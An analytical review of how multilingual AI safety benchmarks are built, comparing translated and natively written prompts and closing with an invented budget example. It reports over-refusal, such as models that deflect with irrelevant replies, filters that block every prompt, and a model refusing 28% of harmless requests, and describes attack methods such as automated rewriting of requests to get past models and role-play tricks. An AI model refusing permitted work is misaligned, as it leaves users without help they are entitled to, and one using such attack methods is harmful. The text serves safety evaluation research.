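Mustafa and Wu say that translation from English is the dominant way of producing data in the 37 benchmarks they cover, dated 2019 to 2026, although they class most of them as hybrids. Some of these hybrids are mostly translated, which makes the claim more convincing than the classification suggests. PolyGuard, a corpus for training safety filters, has 1.91 million samples, 77% of them machine-translated. Mustafa and Wu also class MultiJail as a hybrid, although all its non-English prompts are translations.

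Four of the seven safety benchmarks that receive the top mark are collections of online posts for detecting hate speech or moderating comments, and they contain few requests that a chat model could refuse. One of the other three, BengaliMoralBench, has 3,000 scenarios by 30 Bengali speakers on subjects such as etiquette during power cuts. It tests moral judgement more than willingness to help with a crime.

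Mustafa and Wu's most striking figures come from another of the three, a Chinese benchmark called FLAMES. ChatGPT's unsafe rate was 53% on FLAMES, against 1.6% and 3.1% on two other Chinese-language sets. Mustafa and Wu infer that a model can do well on translated prompts and still fail where local values matter. But they describe the two comparison sets as simpler Chinese prompts, not as translations. FLAMES also uses adversarial wording, which could explain the gap even if Chinese values played no part.

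Only five of the 27 safety benchmarks in the review systematically measure over-refusal, and 18 don't account for dialect or mixed languages. Mustafa and Wu recommend that benchmarks measure over-refusal, account for these language differences, and include a minimum amount of native data. They acknowledge that nobody has shown that better benchmark design makes deployed systems safer.

### How the safety institutes translated their prompts

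Government evaluators also use translated prompts. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the test by national AI safety institutes in which judges and human annotators often disagreed. Participants from Singapore, Kenya, Japan, Canada and elsewhere newly translated over 6,000 prompts, covering nine languages besides English. They tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, which are both old now.

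Most of the source prompts came from English benchmarks, and 48 came from a Japanese dataset. The institutes used both human and machine translation, and native speakers checked the results. Human annotators found 85.1% of one model's responses acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Every other language scored within roughly 10 to 15 points of English. On privacy, English scored below the best other language, by about 8 points for one model and 14 for the other.

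The institutes concluded that literal translation is not enough and that evaluators should adapt names, places and literary references. Their guidelines had required translators to leave proper names unchanged. In Farsi, this mixed two scripts that run in opposite directions, and the Canadian team could not tell how much that affected the answers. The same team found that a prompt about copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* did not test for copyright infringement under Canadian law, because the poem's copyright there had expired in 2016.

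The Canadian team also noted that it had translated its prompts into formal Farsi, while many people chat informally, and that prompts first written in Farsi might give different results. This is a reasonable guess, but it is untested because the exercise included no such prompts.

Even so, the translated prompts exposed some local failures. In 21 of 496 pairs of responses, the English answer was acceptable and the Farsi one was not. In one, a model refused to reveal defence secrets but suggested sharing such information through messaging apps popular with Farsi speakers. The automatic judge passed all 21 Farsi answers, so finding these failures depended more on having a Farsi speaker read the responses than on having one write the prompts.

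### Automated benchmarks and developers' tests

*AIR-BENCH Live* (Naphade, 2026) automates nearly the whole process. Software scans government and policy websites for new rules, language models turn the rules into risk categories and write English prompts for them, and another model translates the prompts into Spanish, Japanese and Portuguese. Human review is optional at several stages. The United States and China supplied 23 of the 31 policy clauses behind the 21 newest categories, and Japan supplied none, so the Japanese prompts for those categories mainly test concerns from other countries' policies.

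Naphade scored 14 models from 0 to 1, where 1 means that a model refused everything. Excluding two models with perfect scores, the average over all four languages was 0.03 lower than the English average. This understates the difference because the four-language average includes English. The other three languages averaged about 0.04 below English, and 0.16 below it for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 got the two perfect scores. Their providers' filters blocked every prompt before it reached the model. Naphade did not measure how many harmless requests the same filters would block.

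Companies' own reports can be much less detailed. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* reports a 0.1% change from Gemini 2.5 Flash in multilingual safety, based on an automated evaluation "across multiple languages". It doesn't name the languages or say how the prompts were produced, so a reader can't tell whether the result covers any local harms.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 reports results on conversations that represent difficult cases in its production data. OpenAI introduced this test because its earlier ones had become too easy. Because the conversations reflect real use, no author has to imagine what a user might ask, as one must when writing prompts natively or for translation. But they measure safety in Swahili only if enough of them are in Swahili, and a company has few such conversations before it launches in Swahili-speaking markets.

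Independent evaluators often build on existing datasets. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026) covers 18 languages and aims to combine existing benchmarks, datasets and attack tools in one protocol. A protocol built this way misses whatever the original benchmarks left out.

### Prompts built country by country

XL-SafetyBench, by Choi and colleagues, replaces the common English source with a separate set of prompts for each of ten countries. Half of its harm subcategories are the same everywhere, and half are specific to one country. A language model with web search generated the country-specific ones, a second model checked them, and two native speakers chose the best. Each country has 450 attack prompts in its main language.

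Ten leading models had an average unsafe rate of 34.5% on the American prompts and 57.0% on those for the United Arab Emirates. Grok-4.20's rate was 3.1% for the United States and 48.2% for Spain, so testing it only on the American prompts would have missed the high rate for Spain. Because the benchmark uses only one language per country, it can't show whether the language or the country context caused the difference.

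The rates are also high by design. An automated attacker rewrote each request to get past three other models, and the team kept only the successful versions. Grok's 48.2% therefore doesn't estimate how often Grok would help a Spaniard who made a harmful request in ordinary words.

Choi and colleagues also tested 27 models built for particular countries. Many of those with low unsafe rates gave irrelevant or incoherent replies instead of refusing. The rates of unsafe and irrelevant replies had a correlation of −0.81, which is partly automatic because one reply can't be both. It is more telling that four of the seven local models with unsafe rates below 35% gave irrelevant or incoherent replies more often than they refused.

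### The case for translation

In *Lost in Translation*, Shukla, Sharma and colleagues (2026) use translated prompts, which make the same requests in each language, as "a controlled probe" of where safety training stops working. To build their benchmark, CompositeHarm, they machine-translated 280 English prompts into five Indian languages and had fluent students correct the translations. They then tested three open models. The last column of the table is 100% minus the other two.

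| Language | Refused | Unsafe | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 39.3% | 4.7% | 56.0% |
| Hindi | 43.8% | 6.1% | 50.1% |
| Marathi | 40.7% | 10.4% | 48.9% |
| Assamese | 29.9% | 10.2% | 59.9% |
| Gujarati | 22.0% | 22.0% | 56.0% |
| Kannada | 21.4% | 21.1% | 57.5% |

The unsafe rate in Gujarati was more than four times the English rate on the same requests. Half of the prompts use tricks such as role-play and the other half describe more ordinary situations, so the team could also see that translation raised the unsafe rate more for the prompts with tricks. Either result would have been hard to show with prompts written separately in each language.

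In Shukla and colleagues' averages, the share of responses in the "neither" group is also the same in English as in Gujarati, and higher than in Hindi. This contradicts their statement that far fewer responses fell into that group in English. Because the design is matched, the comparison shows that something about the prompts or the models must produce much of the large "neither" group in the Indian languages, which they treat as a breakdown caused by language.

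Shukla and colleagues call translated benchmarks a necessary first step but not a sufficient one. They seem right that translated benchmarks aren't sufficient, but "necessary" is too strong, since a developer could start with local prompts and lose only the comparison with English.

### The case for local authors, and for mixing

*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* makes the best argument for involving local people. A benchmark fixes a list of harms in advance, so searching the list more thoroughly can't reveal a harm that isn't on it. The note compares this with cryptography, where specialists spent years studying the mathematics of bank security. But when Ross Anderson surveyed cash machine fraud in 1993, he found that almost all of it came from faulty implementation and human procedures. The note also cites the pulse oximeter, which makers calibrated mostly on light-skinned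 people. The device missed dangerously low blood oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white patients.

The analogy supports using local authors more than using local languages. A Nigerian who knows how a mobile-money scam works can describe it in English, as the TukaBench writers did. Writing in Yoruba adds slang, euphemisms and language mixing, which translation tends to drop, according to the note. These may matter a great deal, but they are a separate benefit, and there is less evidence that they change unsafe rates.

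The note also argues that automated methods can't find the missing entries. XL-SafetyBench casts some doubt on this claim, because a language model with web search proposed its country-specific harms, including *jeonse* fraud. The model had instructions to look beyond the usual list, and native speakers made the final choice. A language model may therefore be able to draft a list of local harms, even if a trustworthy final list needs a local author.

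Mixed sets combine a translated core, which lets an evaluator compare languages, with a local part that covers harms the core lacks. Mustafa and Wu favour them, and the two best-scoring benchmarks in their review, RabakBench and RTP-LX, are mixed. However, the review's scoring system gives credit for several features that large mixed projects have the resources to include. Mixing only helps if the team reports results for each part separately, because a combined unsafe rate would change whenever the proportions changed.

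### Are translated results a lower bound?

*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* says readers should treat its unsafe rates as a lower bound because the prompts are machine-translated. If this were a general rule, an evaluator could run a cheap translated test and know that the true unsafe rate was at least as high as the measured one.

The rule can support a decision only if local versions score at least as high as translated ones nearly every time, and they don't. TukaBench fits the rule fairly well. But a Korean setting lowered average risk scores in ROK-FORTRESS, and local names lowered the unsafe rates of most models in MSafeTemp. Among the natively written Aya prompts, local prompts scored lower than global ones.

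These lower rates may be too low, because of weakened attacks in ROK-FORTRESS and missed harms in Aya. That possibility makes the rate on local prompts uncertain, but it doesn't show that the rate is higher.

The note's results illustrate two more ways the rule can fail. The first is the mix of requests. Across the five non-English languages, 11 of 250 responses to plain requests were unsafe (4.4%), compared with 24 of 125 responses to requests with a passage of context (19.2%). The overall rate of 9.3% depends on having twice as many responses to plain requests as to requests with context. If nearly all real harmful requests in Nigeria were plain, the real rate could easily be below 9.3%.

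The second is false alarms. A small automatic classifier labelled the responses, and no native speaker checked them. If it caught 80% of unsafe responses and wrongly flagged 5% of safe ones, the true rate of unsafe responses would be 5.8%. The classifier flagged none of the 75 English responses, so false alarms are probably rare in English, but they could be more common in Yoruba.

Every confirmed failure on a translated prompt is a real failure, and testing natively written prompts as well can only add to the list. Translated results therefore give a lower bound on the number of known ways a model fails, but not on how often it fails.

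### Choosing between two models

For this decision, translated prompts in the target language are usually the better choice, because they cost little enough to build a large set and tend to produce much the same ranking as local prompts.

A developer who compares two models using only natively written prompts may pick the winner by chance, because the set will probably be small. Translated prompts may exaggerate the winner's lead, or put the models in the wrong order if they are close. Local prompts are worth adding when the models are close or when one comes from a local company. The country-specific models in XL-SafetyBench show why such a comparison should report deflections separately.

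### Deciding whether a language is ready

A launch decision depends on the unsafe rate itself, so the prompts should resemble what local people will send, and natively written ones should carry the most weight. They should include informal language and come with harmless requests on the same subjects. Mustafa and Wu report that, on IndoSafety, models that seemed safe in formal Indonesian gave many more unsafe responses in colloquial Indonesian and in regional languages such as Javanese. Those models could have passed a translated test in formal language.

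Native prompts can also lead evaluators to reject a model that is safe enough. This will happen if the writers were trying to get past the model's safeguards, or if the team kept only the prompts that did. For a launch decision, evaluators should not filter the prompts by how a model responded.

The size of the prompt set matters as much as its origin. To show with 95% confidence that the unsafe rate is below 1%, an evaluator needs about 300 prompts with no unsafe responses, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is just under 0.05. If an evaluator used only 50 excellent native prompts and saw no unsafe responses, the rate could still be nearly 6%.

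### Finding unknown failures

When the goal is to list different failures, local authors are the obvious choice to write the prompts. Using a filter to select among their prompts does no harm, because nobody needs a failure rate. An evaluator who used only translated prompts could report no problems with a kind of fraud because none of the prompts covered it.

Local authors have blind spots as well. Mustafa and Wu describe AraSafe, an Arabic set with 110 contributors from eight countries. About two-thirds of them are from Egypt, so evaluators will learn more from a model's failures about its safety in Egypt than in Morocco. Keeping a translated set alongside the local one guards against authors who focus on topical scandals and forget ordinary crimes.

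Prompt writers should also vary how directly a prompt raises an issue. In another part of XL-SafetyBench, Choi and colleagues tested whether models notice a cultural taboo, such as throwing away bread in Türkiye. Ten leading models recognised 83.2% of the taboos in short, direct requests but only 49.9% when the same taboo was a passing detail in a longer task. These mistakes are mostly social blunders rather than dangerous help, but evaluators could use the same method to find more serious failures.

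### Tracking a model over time

A fixed set of prompts, translated or native, works best for tracking safety across model updates. Translated prompts also let the developer track English and Swahili in parallel. If the rate of harmful responses rises only in Swahili, an update has probably damaged safety in that language specifically.

If evaluators commissioned new native prompts for every release, they would confuse changes in the model with changes in the test. In AIR-BENCH Live, Kimi K2 scored 0.81 on English prompts from the 2024 version of the benchmark and 0.62 on English prompts from the new version, with the same judge. If these scores had come from successive releases, the newer release would have looked much less safe.

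Fixed prompt sets become less useful over time, as OpenAI's earlier tests did, and public ones may end up in training data. A developer should therefore keep its set private and, before switching to a new one, test the same release on both. It should also keep the same judge or relabel the old responses with the new one.

### One budget, two kinds of prompt

Suppose a company wants to launch an assistant in Kenya and has $6,000 to test two models in Swahili. (All figures here are invented.) Translating and checking an English prompt costs $2. Having one Kenyan write a prompt in Swahili and another check it costs $12. Labeling the two models' responses by hand adds $1 each, so the total is $4 per translated prompt and $14 per native one.

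The company buys a set of translated prompts (300 harmful and 150 harmless) for $1,800 and a set of natively written prompts (200 harmful and 100 harmless) for $4,200. It will launch a model only if the unsafe rate is at most 5% and the model refuses at most 10% of harmless prompts.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe, translated harmful prompts | 12 of 300 (4%) | 27 of 300 (9%) |
| Unsafe, native harmful prompts | 20 of 200 (10%) | 24 of 200 (12%) |
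| Refused, translated harmless prompts | 9 of 150 (6%) | 6 of 150 (4%) |
| Refused, native harmless prompts | 28 of 100 (28%) | 8 of 100 (8%) |

Model A meets both limits on the translated prompts and beats Model B by 5 points, with a 95% interval of 1.1 to 8.9 even without pairing, so the company would probably launch it if it tested only those prompts. Model A fails both limits on the native prompts. Its unsafe rate has an interval of 6.6% to 14.9%, so chance is unlikely to explain why it exceeds that limit, and the model refuses more than a quarter of ordinary Kenyan requests.

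Spending all the money on translation would have bought 1,000 harmful and 500 harmless prompts. The interval for Model A's lead would have narrowed to between 2.9 and 7.1 points, and the company would have been more confident in a bad launch. Spending it all on native prompts would have bought about 285 harmful and 143 harmless prompts. At the same rates, the company would have known that neither model was ready, but Model A's 2-point lead would have had a margin of error of plus or minus 5 points.

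With the split budget, the company should launch neither model yet, and it could reasonably choose to improve either one. Model A is probably safer, but part of its advantage may come from refusing too much, and Model B already handles harmless requests well.

The company can start with the failures on native prompts. If 11 of Model A's 20 unsafe answers concern mobile-money fraud, the company could translate the native prompts into English and check whether the model fails there too. Translating all 200 and labeling only Model A's answers would cost another $600. Similar failures in English would suggest that the model lacks training on the subject, while safe answers would suggest that its safety training in Swahili is weak.

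After the fix, the 300 translated prompts can be reused to check that nothing else got worse. If the company trained on the native prompts about mobile money, those can't be reused as a test. A hundred new ones, tested on one model, would cost $1,300, and the plan leaves no money for them. Buying 100 fewer native prompts in the first round would have freed enough money, but it would also have widened that round's intervals.
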